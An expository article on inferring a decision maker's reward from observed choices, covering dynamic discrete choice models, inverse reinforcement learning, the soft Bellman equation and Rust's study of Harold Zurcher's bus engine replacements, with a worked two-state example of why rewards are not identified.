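# Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes: Inferring an Expert's Reward from Observed Choices

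## How an expert's choices become a statistical model

Structural estimation of Markov decision processes is a family of statistical methods for inferring what a decision maker values from a record of their choices. The researcher assumes that the choices solve a problem of planning under uncertainty, and estimates the unknown reward as the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. Economists have used this approach since the 1980s to study decisions such as when to change occupation or whether to renew a patent, and they call their models dynamic discrete choice models. Machine-learning researchers took up the same task in 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

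The two fields, one in economics and the other in machine learning, began independently and arrived at nearly the same equations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey published in August, describes how they differ in solving the decision problem, accounting for behaviour that looks random, and using the reward. Economists mostly want to predict how people will respond to changed conditions, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to train machines from expert demonstrations. Rust's *Structural estimation of Markov decision processes* (1994), a chapter of the *Handbook of Econometrics*, is a key reference on the economists' side.

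### The Markov decision process

Both fields describe repeated choice with a Markov decision process (MDP). *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) illustrates its parts with a model of retirement. Each year an older worker is in some state s, made up of age, health, marital status and accumulated pension rights. The worker chooses an action a, either to keep working or to retire. The action brings a reward r(s,a), here the benefit of the year's consumption minus the burden of working. The transition law p(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each state next year, which depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight the worker puts on next year's value relative to this year's.

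A policy, in this vocabulary, is a rule π(a|s) that gives the probability of each action in each state. (Economists also use the word for what governments do; "measure" serves for that here.) The decision maker wants the policy with the highest expected value of r(s₀,a₀) + β r(s₁,a₁) + β² r(s₂,a₂) and so on. If V(s) stands for the highest value attainable from state s, it satisfies Bellman's equation:

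V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + β E( V(s′) | s,a ) ]

The expression in square brackets, usually written Q(s,a), is the value of taking action a now and choosing optimally afterward. The equation has exactly one solution, because substituting any two guesses for V into the right-hand side produces two functions that are at most β times as far apart as the guesses were. Repeated substitution therefore converges to that solution from any starting guess.

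### Copying the choices or recovering the reward

A researcher with a log of states and actions could estimate only the expert's policy. Behavioural cloning does this by fitting π(a|s) to the recorded pairs as an ordinary prediction problem, without assuming that the actions were good. Economists' "reduced-form" models similarly summarise behaviour without estimating preferences. Recovering the reward requires stronger assumptions and much more computation, so it needs a justification.

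Economists' justification for structural estimation goes back to a criticism of their own forecasting models. In the 1970s they compared untried policies using large systems of estimated equations for consumption, investment and wages, and they kept the equations the same under each policy. Lucas (1976) objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such equations summarise the decision rules of people who look ahead, and that a new policy changes those rules because it changes the future people face.

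One of Lucas's worked examples was a tax credit for business investment, which earlier estimates had treated as permanent. In his simple model, a frequent but short-lived credit raises the capital stock that firms want by about seven times as much as a permanent one, because firms hurry to invest before it lapses. If the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, the effect is about 4.5 times as large, though Lucas expected this figure to shrink somewhat under more realistic delays. The firms' technology and aims are the same in all these cases. Only the rule governing when the credit starts and ends differs, and this difference makes an equation fitted under one rule misleading under another.

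Rust (1985), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, cited this argument as a reason to estimate the objective behind individual decisions, and added that only a model with an explicit objective lets the researcher test whether the decision maker is solving the assumed problem. Rawat and Rust give a recent example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little over time that past data hardly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed market outcomes under other rates. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A reduced-form study could have made some of these predictions if the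 tax had varied more, but it could not have compared welfare, because that requires estimates of preferences.

Engineers had other reasons to infer a reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) named two: finding out what a natural system is optimising, and teaching a machine a skill by apprenticeship. McGill University's course slides (2024) still use bee foraging as an example of the first. The second matters because people who can perform a task often cannot write down its reward. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out, a driver knows how to behave near pedestrians and stop signs but would find it hard to put an exact number on how much more the pedestrians matter. The same article quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

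Engineers make a point similar to Lucas's when they discuss transferability. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe a learner whose environment contains states that the expert's did not. A table copied from the expert's actions has no entry for these states, but a reward based on general features of a state can still rank the options there, and the learner can plan with it. This assumes that the recovered reward is the expert's own, although many different rewards can fit the same choices.

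### One unexpected choice

In Bellman's equation one action generally attains the maximum, so the optimal policy is deterministic and gives the best action in each state probability 1 and the others probability 0. But in real records, two workers of the same age, health, marital status and pension rights make different choices, and one retires while the other stays. Whatever reward the researcher tries, the model gives one of these choices probability zero unless the two actions tie. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so a single zero makes it zero, and every candidate reward fits equally badly. Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy.

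Economists handle this by assuming that the decision maker knows more than the researcher. The full state is the pair (s,ε), where s is what both the decision maker and the researcher see, and ε is a list of choice shocks, one for each action, that only the decision maker sees. The decision maker still chooses optimally and without randomising, but the choice looks random to the researcher, who sees only s. The researcher therefore models the choice probability π(a|s). Three assumptions about the shocks turn this idea into formulas.

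### The assumptions about the shocks

The first assumption is additivity. The reward for action a is r(s,a) + ε(a), where the shock ε(a) averages zero and can take any value on the real line. Any action can therefore be the best one if its shock is large enough, so no recorded choice has probability zero. In the retirement model, the shocks are passing changes in how much the worker values leisure. Aguirregabiria and Mira note that additive shocks cannot represent any unrecorded differences between people in how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to them.

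The next assumption, conditional independence, says that once today's state and action are given, today's shocks have no further effect on tomorrow's state, and tomorrow's shocks depend at most on tomorrow's state. The expected future value E( V(s′) | s,a ) then no longer involves ε, so the researcher can solve the problem over observed states alone. Rust introduced the assumption for this reason. Without it, each evaluation of the model would require numerical integration over an unknown function.

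The assumption requires that anything the researcher fails to record be short-lived. An unrecorded illness may push a worker into retirement this year, but it cannot affect next year's recorded health. Lasting unrecorded differences between people violate the assumption. Aguirregabiria and Mira discuss a study by Keane and Wolpin (1997) of young men's careers, in which unrecorded skills at age 16 affect both schooling and later earnings. A researcher who ignored such skills could overstate the returns to schooling. Researchers usually address this problem by assuming a small number of hidden types of person and averaging the likelihood over them, which requires solving the decision problem once for each type.

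The last assumption fixes the distribution. The shocks are independent across actions and follow the type 1 extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution with a common scale σ, so that

P( ε(a) ≤ x ) = exp( −exp( −x/σ − γ ) )

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, which sets the mean to zero. The attraction of this family is that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is again Gumbel. Normal shocks lack the property and force the researcher back to numerical integration. Rust was candid in 1985 that saving computer time was a reason for the choice, and foresaw more general distributions if computing became cheap. Independence across actions is the restrictive part once there are more than two options. An unrecorded illness, for instance, would lower the pay-off from office work and from manual work together.

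### The softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation

The formulas now follow in a few lines. Let V(s) be the soft value function, the expected value of being in state s before the shocks are known, and let

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E( V(s′) | s,a ).

Once the shocks arrive, the decision maker takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The probability that this largest value is at most x is the product, over actions, of the probabilities that each value is at most x. Multiplying the Gumbel formulas adds up their inner exponentials, and the product is

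exp( −exp( −x/σ − γ ) · Σₐ exp( Q(s,a)/σ ) ).

This is the same Gumbel distribution moved to the right by σ times the logarithm of the sum. Since the original had mean zero, the amount of the move is the mean of the maximum:

V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp( Q(s,a)/σ )

Economists call this the log-sum formula. The choice probabilities come from it by differentiation. Suppose Q(s,a) rises by a tiny amount. The expected maximum rises by that amount in the cases where a is the chosen action and otherwise stays put, so the derivative of V(s) with respect to Q(s,a) is the probability of choosing a. Rust took this result from the theory of one-off choices and proved that it carries over to the dynamic problem. Carrying out the differentiation, with k running over all available actions, gives

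π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a)/σ ) / Σₖ exp( Q(s,k)/σ ).

Economists know this rule as the multinomial logit, machine-learning researchers as the softmax. Substituting the definition of Q into the log-sum formula gives the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp( [ r(s,a) + β E( V(s′) | s,a ) ] / σ )

The smoothed Bellman equation replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a log-sum, which is a smooth approximation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that the smoothed equation also has exactly one solution. The log-sum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so each substitution again multiplies the gap between any two guesses by at most β.

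The scale σ governs how closely choices track value. If continuing to work is worth 1 unit more than retiring, the worker continues with probability 0.98 when σ is 0.25, 0.73 when σ is 1, and 0.56 when σ is 4. The rule approaches the deterministic policy as σ falls towards zero, and the two choices approach equal probability as σ grows. Multiplying σ and every reward by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers commonly set σ to 1 and measure rewards in units of the shocks. The rule can also be derived without shocks, by assuming that the decision maker gains directly from randomising. Kang proves that it is impossible to distinguish the two explanations from any record of states and actions.

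Taking logarithms of the softmax rule and using the log-sum formula for its denominator yields an identity that many estimators rely on:

V(s) = Q(s,a) − σ log π(a|s), for every action a

The left side does not depend on a, even though both terms on the right do, because workers choose their actions partly based on their shocks. A worker who takes an action that few others take in the same state must have drawn a large shock in its favour, and the average shock among those who choose a is exactly −σ log π(a|s). In the example with σ equal to 1, let Q be 1 for working and 0 for retiring. The average shock is then 0.31 among those who work and 1.31 among those who retire, so Q plus the average shock is 1.31 for both groups, which is V(s).

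The identity is useful in practice because π(a|s) can be estimated by counting choices. Given the choice frequencies in a state, the value of one action there is enough to calculate V(s) and the value of every other action. The frequencies alone give only differences in value, since Q(s,a) − Q(s,k) = σ log π(a|s) − σ log π(k|s).

### The likelihood

Let θ collect the unknown parameters of the reward and the transition law. The data for one person are a trajectory of states and actions, (s₀,a₀), (s₁,a₁), and so on up to period T. Rust proved that under these assumptions the probability of the trajectory, given its starting point, is

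L(θ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁; θ)

with the product running over periods 1 to T. Each period contributes the probability of reaching the state and then the probability of the action in it. Nothing earlier enters, because the current state already holds everything in the observed past that bears on the current choice. For many people, the researcher multiplies their trajectories' probabilities together, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes the result largest.

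The logarithm of the product is a sum of choice terms and transition terms, so the researcher can first estimate the transition law from the recorded moves between states, without a theory of choice, and then hold it fixed while fitting the reward to the choice terms. The two-step estimate still converges to the true parameter values as data accumulate, but it is somewhat less precise than estimating both parts jointly. In the retirement model, the first step covers how health and marital status change from year to year and how earnings feed into pension rights. The second step takes more computation because each trial value of the reward parameters implies a different V, so the researcher has to solve the soft Bellman equation again before computing any choice probabilities. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm does this inside its search over θ.

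### What the researcher estimates, fixes and assumes

The researcher mainly wants to estimate the reward parameters. Since choices alone do not determine a reward for every state and action, the researcher usually gives the reward function r a form with a few coefficients. The retirement model has six, including the worker's aversion to risk and the burden of a year's work. Rawat and Rust report that researchers often fix the discount factor β in advance, although Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that the data can determine it under certain restrictions on the reward. β is hard to infer from choices because a worker who stays in a job that will bring a larger pension may be patient, or may simply not mind the work.

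Every estimate assumes that the decision maker chooses optimally, given the shocks, and has rational expectations, meaning that their beliefs about transitions match the true transition law. Lucas credits the term "rational expectations" to the economist John Muth. The policy depends on what the decision maker expects to happen, but the data only show what did happen. Assuming rational expectations lets the researcher estimate p from recorded transitions and also use it as the decision maker's beliefs in Q. If workers wrongly expect a pension cut and retire early to avoid it, a researcher who makes this assumption will attribute their choices to a dislike of work.

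Predictions rely on the same assumption. Aguirregabiria and Mira describe how Karlstrom, Palme and Svensson (2004) used an estimated retirement model to simulate a three-year delay in benefits. Such a simulation keeps the estimated reward, changes the pension rules and solves the decision problem again, assuming that workers understand the new rules and plan around them. Lucas had some confidence in forecasts for measures that people understand in advance, but thought forecasting impossible for measures that depend on fooling people.

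## Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The standard test case for these methods comes from the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin, where Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance, decided every month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used Zurcher's records to infer how costly he considered an ageing engine to be. Engineers had long started from known costs and derived the best replacement rule, so Rust described the study as solving the "inverse" problem. Ng and Russell published their algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning 13 years later.

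Rust conceded that few readers would care about bus engines for their own sake. The case appealed to him because the model's assumptions are easier to believe when one experienced person makes all the decisions. Zurcher had worked in bus maintenance for more than 20 years, long enough to learn how engines wear, and his job gave him a reason to decide well.

### The records

Zurcher gave Rust maintenance records for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. They contain a monthly odometer reading for each bus and a diary of every repair. Rust estimated the model on 104 of the buses, in four groups: 15 Grumman buses from 1983, four Chance buses fitted for wheelchairs from 1981, 48 GMC buses from 1979 (group 3) and 37 GMC buses from 1975 (group 4). He left out the older buses partly because he had no replacement costs for them. The company had also moved older buses to charter work and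 quieter routes, which is a way to preserve their engines, but the model treats mileage as outside Zurcher's control.

The replacement was usually an engine that the company's own shop had rebuilt, which Zurcher considered at least as good as a new one. When a part fails on an engine with few miles, it makes sense to fix the part, but on an engine with many miles, other parts will probably fail soon, and it may be cheaper to replace the whole engine before they do.

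The 104 buses supply 8,156 monthly decisions, nearly all of them decisions not to replace the engine. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018), 45 of the buses never had an engine replaced, 58 had one replacement and one had two. That makes 60 replacements, 33 of them in group 4.

### Why a single mileage threshold fails

Rust began with a model simple enough to solve on paper. The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, running costs rise with x, and replacing the engine resets x to zero. The best policy is therefore to keep the engine until its mileage passes a threshold, then replace it at the next opportunity.

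If Zurcher had followed such a rule, he would have replaced engines at nearly the same mileage, but the full records show replacements at between 82,400 and 387,300 miles. Differences between bus types explain only part of this range. Within group 4, Zurcher replaced one engine at 121,300 miles, while another was still in service at 352,450 miles when the records ended. No single threshold is consistent with both, so this model is statistically degenerate, like the retirement model without shocks.

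Researchers often reconcile a rule like this with the data by adding a random error to its predictions. Rust thought this inconsistent, because it derives the rule by assuming that Zurcher optimises and then fits it by assuming that he departs from the optimum at random. He instead put choice shocks into the decision problem itself. A shock to keeping the engine could be a failed component that sends the bus into the shop, or a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly. A shock to replacing it could be a shortage of free service bays or a surplus of rebuilt engines.

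The rest of the reward is −c(x) if Zurcher keeps the engine, where c(x) is the monthly running cost at mileage x, and −RC if he replaces it, where RC is the replacement cost. Only the increase in running cost with mileage affects the choice, so Rust set c(0) to zero. The running cost covers maintenance, fuel, insurance and Zurcher's own estimate of the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. Rust had no maintenance bills or breakdown records, so he could estimate only the total.

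### The nested fixed point algorithm

With shocks in the model, no formula gives the solution, so a computer has to find it. Rust divided mileage into 90 bins of 5,000 miles and let x be the bin number, so an engine with 300,000 miles has x = 60. In the main version, running costs are linear, with c(x) = 0.001·θx, so the reward has two unknowns, RC and θ.

The estimation starts with the mileage transitions. In group 4, a bus stayed in the same bin in 39.2% of months, moved up one bin in 59.5% and moved up two in 1.3%. These frequencies estimate the transition law. The program then searches for RC and θ as follows:

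1. Choose trial values of RC and θ, with the discount factor β fixed in advance.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for those values. With the shock scale set to 1 and j standing for the number of bins the bus moves up in a month, it reads V(x) = log [ exp( −0.001·θx + β E V(x+j) ) + exp( −RC + β E V(j) ) ].
3. Use the softmax rule to turn the solution into a probability of replacement in each bin.
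4. Multiply together the probabilities of all the recorded choices to get the likelihood.
5. Use the slope of the log-likelihood to pick better values of RC and θ, and go back to step 2 until no change improves the fit.

The function V that solves the equation in step 2 is a "fixed point", because substituting it into the right-hand side returns it unchanged. The algorithm is named for solving this fixed-point problem inside every round of the search. At the end, Rust re-estimated all the parameters together, including the transition probabilities. The estimates hardly changed, but the joint estimation gives standard errors that account for the uncertainty in the transition probabilities.

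Step 2 is the hard part. Repeated substitution is certain to converge, but each round only multiplies the error by about β. Rust set β to 0.9999, so each additional correct decimal digit takes about 23,000 rounds. Rust therefore switched to Newton's method after a few rounds of substitution. Newton's method treats the soft Bellman equation as 90 equations in 90 unknowns, replaces them with straight-line approximations around the current guess, and solves the resulting linear system. Close to the solution, each round roughly doubles the number of correct digits. The same linear system gives the slopes needed in step 5.

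Rust needed about 60 seconds on an IBM PC to solve the equation once. Computing the likelihood and its slopes for roughly 16,000 bus-months took another 180 seconds, so each set of parameter values he tried took about four minutes. Because a bus moves up at most two bins in a month, most entries in the linear system are zero, and routines that exploited this cut the solution time to below 30 seconds.

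Rawat and Rust note that each Newton step takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states, unless the problem has special structure to exploit. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the work by eight. Adding a second state variable with 90 values, such as a measure of engine condition, raises the number of states from 90 to 8,100 and the work by a factor of 729,000. At the speed of Rust's PC, a single solution would have taken well over a year. Later researchers have avoided much of this computation with estimators that do not solve the decision problem again for every trial value.

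### A dispute about speed

Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, proposed removing the inner solution. Their method uses a general-purpose optimiser to choose the parameters and the value of V in every mileage bin together, maximising the likelihood subject to the constraint that the soft Bellman equation holds in each bin. Zhang (2014), in *Constrained Optimization Approach to Estimation of Structural Models*, points out that this saves computation because the constraints need to hold only at the last step. Before then, the optimiser can try values of V that do not solve the equation for any parameters, whereas the nested algorithm computes an exact solution even for trial parameters that are then discarded.

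Su and Judd showed that both methods solve the same estimation problem and yield the same estimates. They then simulated bus records, using Rust's estimates for groups 1 to 3 as the true parameter values. On these records, their own method was up to three orders of magnitude faster.

Five economists, including Rust, replied in *Comment on "Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models"* (Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues, 2016). They pointed out that Su and Judd had solved the inner problem by repeated substitution alone, without the Newton steps in Rust's original program. Repeated substitution is mathematically bound to be slow when β is near 1, so that point doesn't depend on trusting Rust, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. An earlier working paper, Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues' *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models: Comment*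 (2015), reports that with β at 0.995, Su and Judd's version of the nested algorithm needed nearly 750,000 substitutions per estimation, while the version with Newton steps needed about 145 substitutions and 55 Newton steps.

The switch works so well because, after a few rounds of repeated substitution, the guess for V has almost the right shape and most of the remaining error is a constant added to every state's value. Further substitution shrinks this constant very slowly when β is near 1, while one Newton step removes it.

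In the rerun, which used Su and Judd's own code for their method, both methods estimated the whole bus model from 6,000 observations in less than a tenth of a second. The nested algorithm converged in all 1,250 runs at each discount factor, while the constrained method failed in 0 to 44 of them, depending on the discount factor. The nested algorithm was faster with larger samples. The trend lines that Iskhakov and colleagues fitted imply that a million observations would take it about 1 second and the constrained method about 16, although the constrained method's times varied widely around its line. They still recommended the constrained method to researchers with moderate samples who would rather not write a special-purpose solver. Both methods maximize the same likelihood, so the choice between them does not affect the estimate of what Zurcher valued.

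### The estimates in dollars

For group 4, with β fixed at 0.9999, Rust estimated RC at 10.075 and θ at 2.293, with standard errors of 1.58 and 0.64. These numbers are in units of the choice shocks. Converting them to dollars requires one amount from outside the model, and Zurcher supplied it. Replacing an engine in group 4 cost $7,513 on average: $4,343 for parts, $2,870 for the labour of overhauling the engine, and $300 for taking the old one out and putting the new one in. The conversion is then

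$7,513 / 10.075 = $745.71 per unit

0.001 × 2.293 × $745.71 = $1.71

Each additional 5,000 miles on the engine therefore raises the perceived running cost by about $1.71 a month (Rust reports $1.70). At 300,000 miles, the increase is 60 times as large, so the bus costs about $103 a month more to run than one with a newly replaced engine. The conversion to dollars assumes that Zurcher counted only parts and labour as the cost of replacing an engine. If he also counted the days a bus spent off the road, each unit of cost in the model would be worth more dollars, and the estimated running cost would rise in proportion.

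Replacing an engine for $7,513 to save $103 a month can be worthwhile partly because the saving lasts for years, and a manager with β near 1 counts nearly all of it. The shocks account for much of the rest. In a state where the probability of replacement is 3%, the average shock in favour of replacement, among the engines actually replaced, is −log 0.03, or about 3.5 units, worth some $2,600. In the fitted model, then, Zurcher typically replaced an engine in a month when something Rust could not see, such as a major part failing or a rebuilt engine being available, made replacement far more attractive than usual.

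Rust used the dollar figures to explain why Zurcher replaced engines in the newer group 3 buses 57,600 miles earlier on average than those in group 4, even though they cost about 25% more to replace. He estimated that running costs rise more than twice as fast in the newer buses. He puts the rise for those buses at $3.75 a month per 5,000 miles, though his published estimates work out at $3.91. The explanation is plausible, but once the replacement cost is known to be higher, faster-rising running costs are the main way the model can produce earlier replacement, and Rust had no maintenance bills to check this against.

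### Did Zurcher look ahead?

All these figures depend on β being 0.9999, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 0.1% a year. Rust also estimated the model with β at 0. A manager with that discount factor is myopic and replaces an engine only when that costs less this month, including the shocks.

The myopic model requires much higher running costs to explain the same choices. The group 4 estimates become about 7.6 for RC and 71.5 for θ, and the same conversion gives about $70 a month for every 5,000 miles, 41 times the earlier figure. A bus with 300,000 miles would cost roughly $4,200 a month more to run than one with a new engine. Since a myopic manager ignores all later savings, this month's running cost alone has to justify replacing the engine.

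Yet the two models fit almost equally well. For group 4, the log-likelihood is −3304.155 for the forward-looking model (β = 0.9999) and −3306.028 for the myopic model (β = 0), so the records are only about 6.5 times as probable under the forward-looking model. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 3.746, which gives a p-value of 0.053. Rust wrote that the data "clearly reject" the myopic model. That is too strong for group 4, where the result misses the usual 5% standard. The p-value is 0.029 for groups 1 to 3 and about 0.0004 for all four groups together, but the pooled test of all four assumes that costs are the same in every group, which Rust's own comparison of the groups rejected.

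Christopher Ferrall, an economist at Queen's University in Canada, later recomputed these tests with new code. In a working paper, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (2021), he found a p-value of 0.078 for group 4 and concluded that the case against myopia was weaker than Rust had claimed. His reconstructed mileage data differed slightly from Rust's, and he did not yet know why. By the time of the 2023 journal article of the same title, he had found the reason and replicated all six of Rust's main tests, with p-values "essentially the same" as the originals.

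The cause was that Rust's program rounded mileage up to the next bin instead of down. In most months this made no difference, because it shifted the mileage at the start and end of the month by the same amount. In a month with a replacement, though, the bus could never count as having stayed in the lowest bin. The correction changes 33 monthly transitions in group 4, one for each replacement. It lowers the log-likelihoods of the myopic and forward-looking models by nearly the same amount, so the p-value moves only from 0.053 to 0.052 and the result remains borderline. The figure of 0.078 is therefore out of date.

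### Why the test is so weak

One reason is the small number of replacements. Another is that the two models' predictions differ mainly at mileages that few engines reached. In the forward-looking model, the monthly probability of replacement rises slowly and levels off at about 7% by 450,000 miles. In the myopic model, it exceeds 20% at that mileage. Rust had very few observations beyond 300,000 miles, and no engine reached 400,000.

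The most serious reason is that the test depends on the assumed shape of the cost function. Rust fitted several shapes to the group 4 choices at both discount factors:

| Running cost as a function of mileage | Log-likelihood, β = 0.9999 | Log-likelihood, β = 0 | Twice the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −163.584 | −165.458 | 3.75 |
| Square root | −163.395 | −164.143 | 1.50 |
| Quadratic | −163.402 | −163.771 | 0.74 |
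| Cubic | −162.885 | −162.988 | 0.21 |
| Hyperbolic | −165.423 | −174.023 | 17.20 |
| Any function at all | −138.556 | −138.556 | 0 |

Values above 3.84 in the last column are rejections at the 5% level, and only the hyperbolic function produces one. Under that function, costs stay nearly flat for most of an engine's life and then rise steeply towards 455,000 miles, and it fits worse than any other shape in the table. With a square-root function, which Rust liked as much as the linear one, the p-value is about 0.22. When costs can take any shape, the difference vanishes, because a myopic manager with the right cost in each bin will replace engines at exactly the observed rates. Rust recognised that β cannot be inferred from choices alone, without some prior knowledge of the reward.

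The data also provide little evidence of how patient Zurcher was, if he did look ahead. Changing β from 0.9999 to 0.98 or 0.999999 made almost no difference to the fit. At 0.98 a month, a dollar a year from now is worth 78 cents today, and at 0.999999 it is worth practically a full dollar. Raising the replacement cost and lowering β both delay replacements, so a change in one can largely offset a change in the other.

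Evidence from outside the choice records persuaded Rust. He thought it implausible that running costs would climb as fast as the myopic model requires. He also showed Zurcher the replacement curves from different versions of the model and asked which best described his own behaviour. Zurcher picked the curves from the linear and square-root versions, which level off at 7% or 8% after 350,000 miles, and said that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. They rise slowly because an engine that has gone 400,000 miles has already had many of its parts replaced. Zurcher's answers support the forward-looking reward, but he was describing his own behaviour to a researcher who had already fitted the curves.

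### Same fit, different predictions

The two rewards lead to different predictions when prices change. Rust computed how many engines per bus Zurcher would replace each year at different prices for parts. Rust had fitted both the myopic and forward-looking models to behaviour at the actual price of $4,343, so their predictions agree there. The myopic model predicts more replacements than the forward-looking one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices.

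A manager who looks ahead and expects a price cut to last responds to it less than a myopic manager does. Both see that replacement is cheaper this month, but the manager who looks ahead also finds it less costly to keep the old engine, because replacing it later will be cheaper too. Engine prices had barely varied during the ten years of records, so Rust could not test either prediction. A reduced-form regression of replacements on price would have as little variation to work with as in the case of the Danish car tax. The structural model does produce a definite curve, but the curve depends on the value of β that the researcher has assumed.

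Rust also tested the assumption that the shocks have no lasting effects. If it holds, last month's decision should not help predict this month's once mileage is known. Rust found no strong evidence against this in group 4 (p = 0.15), but he did in groups 1 to 3 (p = 0.004), perhaps because those buses differed in lasting ways that the records do not show. This is one reason later work often uses the group 4 estimates. Rust's model also assumes that the manager makes decisions monthly. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) fits the same records with a model in which he reconsiders at random moments, and estimates both the costs and how often he reconsiders.

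In Rust's model, Zurcher cares only about the expected discounted sum of monthly rewards, so he is indifferent to whether he learns about a future cost early or late. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lets him care about when he learns. This timing is relevant because replacing an engine means a certain expense now but settles much of the uncertainty about breakdowns, while keeping the old one leaves it open. The paper also lets him dislike risk and value the fares that a running bus brings in.

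Lu and colleagues tested the standard form, which is a special case of theirs, against the general form and rejected it. Their estimates suggest that Zurcher preferred uncertainty to be resolved late. They also found that the standard form understates the maintenance cost per mile and overstates his aversion to risk. To show how much the choice of form can matter, they imagined a programme that removed the month-to-month uncertainty about mileage, and calculated the sure monthly payment that would leave Zurcher indifferent. It is $120 under the general form and $61.60 under the standard one. Zurcher never faced such an offer, so the bus records don't show directly which figure is closer to his own valuation.

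## A two-state example of rewards that choices cannot tell apart

Researchers could not determine Harold Zurcher's discount factor with certainty from his records. But even with unlimited data and knowledge of the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, a researcher cannot work out the reward from choices alone. A constructed example with two states shows why.

### Two rewards that fit perfectly

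An engine is either new or worn, and each month a manager keeps it or replaces it. If the manager keeps it, next month's engine is worn, whatever its state now, and if the manager replaces it, next month's engine is new. The discount factor β is 0.9 and the shock scale σ is 1. In a very long record, the manager replaces 10% of new engines and 40% of worn ones.

The researcher wants four numbers, the reward for each action in each state. Suppose that replacing pays 0 in both states. By the value identity, V(s) = Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) for either action, and Q for replacing is 0.9 times the value of a new engine. Therefore

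V(new) = 0.9 V(new) − log 0.1

V(worn) = 0.9 V(new) − log 0.4

The first equation gives V(new) = 23.03, and the second then gives V(worn) = 21.64. Applying the same identity to keeping the engine gives r(s,keep) = V(s) + log π(keep|s) − 0.9 V(worn), which is 3.44 for a new engine and 1.65 for a worn one. Kang proves that this calculation has exactly one solution for any number of states.

If the reward for keeping the engine is instead 0 in both states, the same steps give V(worn) = 5.11 and V(new) = 4.70, and the reward for replacing is −1.83 for a new engine and −0.04 for a worn one.

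| | Running-cost reward | Penalty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | 3.44 | 0 |
| Keep a worn engine | 1.65 | 0 |
| Replace a new engine | 0 | −1.83 |
| Replace a worn engine | 0 | −0.04 |

The running-cost reward describes a manager who gets less out of a worn engine and for whom replacement costs the same at any age. The penalty reward describes a manager whose budget excludes running costs but who must explain to the board any decision to scrap a nearly new engine. This second manager prefers a worn engine because it can be replaced with almost no penalty whenever a reason comes up.

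Both rewards imply replacement probabilities of exactly 0.1 and 0.4, so they give every possible record the same likelihood and are observationally equivalent. Under the running-cost reward, replacing a worn engine loses 1.65 now and gains 0.9 × (23.03 − 21.64) = 1.25 later, a net loss of 0.41. Under the penalty reward, it loses 0.04 now and 0.36 later, again a net loss of 0.41. The softmax rule depends only on this net loss and turns it into a replacement probability of 0.4.

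### When replacement becomes unreliable

Suppose the workshop becomes less reliable, so that replacing an engine yields a new one only half the time and a worn one otherwise. The researcher solves the model again with the new transition probabilities.

The predicted probability of replacing a worn engine falls from 0.40 to 0.28 with the running-cost reward but rises to 0.44 with the penalty reward. The fall is intuitive, since replacement is now less beneficial. The rise occurs because a manager with the penalty reward prefers to end up with a worn engine, and replacement now sometimes leads to one.

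For a manager who starts with a worn engine, the change also implies a loss of 1.9 units of value under the running-cost reward but a gain of 0.7 under the penalty reward. No amount of data from the old workshop would help the researcher choose between these results.

### How many rewards fit

With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the data provide only n(k−1) independent numbers, which is one too few for each state. The example has four rewards and two observed probabilities, and we supplied the two missing numbers by assuming a payoff for one action in each state.

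Rust pointed out in 1994 that these models are not identified, which means that even unlimited data would not determine their parameters. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed exactly what else must be assumed. If the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and both the current reward and the future value of one reference action, then exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the choice probabilities. But if any of these are fixed at different values, there is again a set of rewards that fits just as well, so the data cannot show which values are right.

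Magnac and Thesmar also found a quantity that the data do determine once the discount factor and shock distribution are fixed. It is the difference in value between taking some action now followed by the reference action next period, and taking the reference action in both periods, with optimal choices afterwards in either case. If replacing is the reference action in the example, keeping a new engine now and replacing it next month is worth 3.44 more than replacing in both months. For a worn engine, the difference is 1.65. Each difference is the same under the running-cost reward as under the penalty reward.

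The whole set of rewards that fit follows from the value identity. Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E( V(s′) | s,a )

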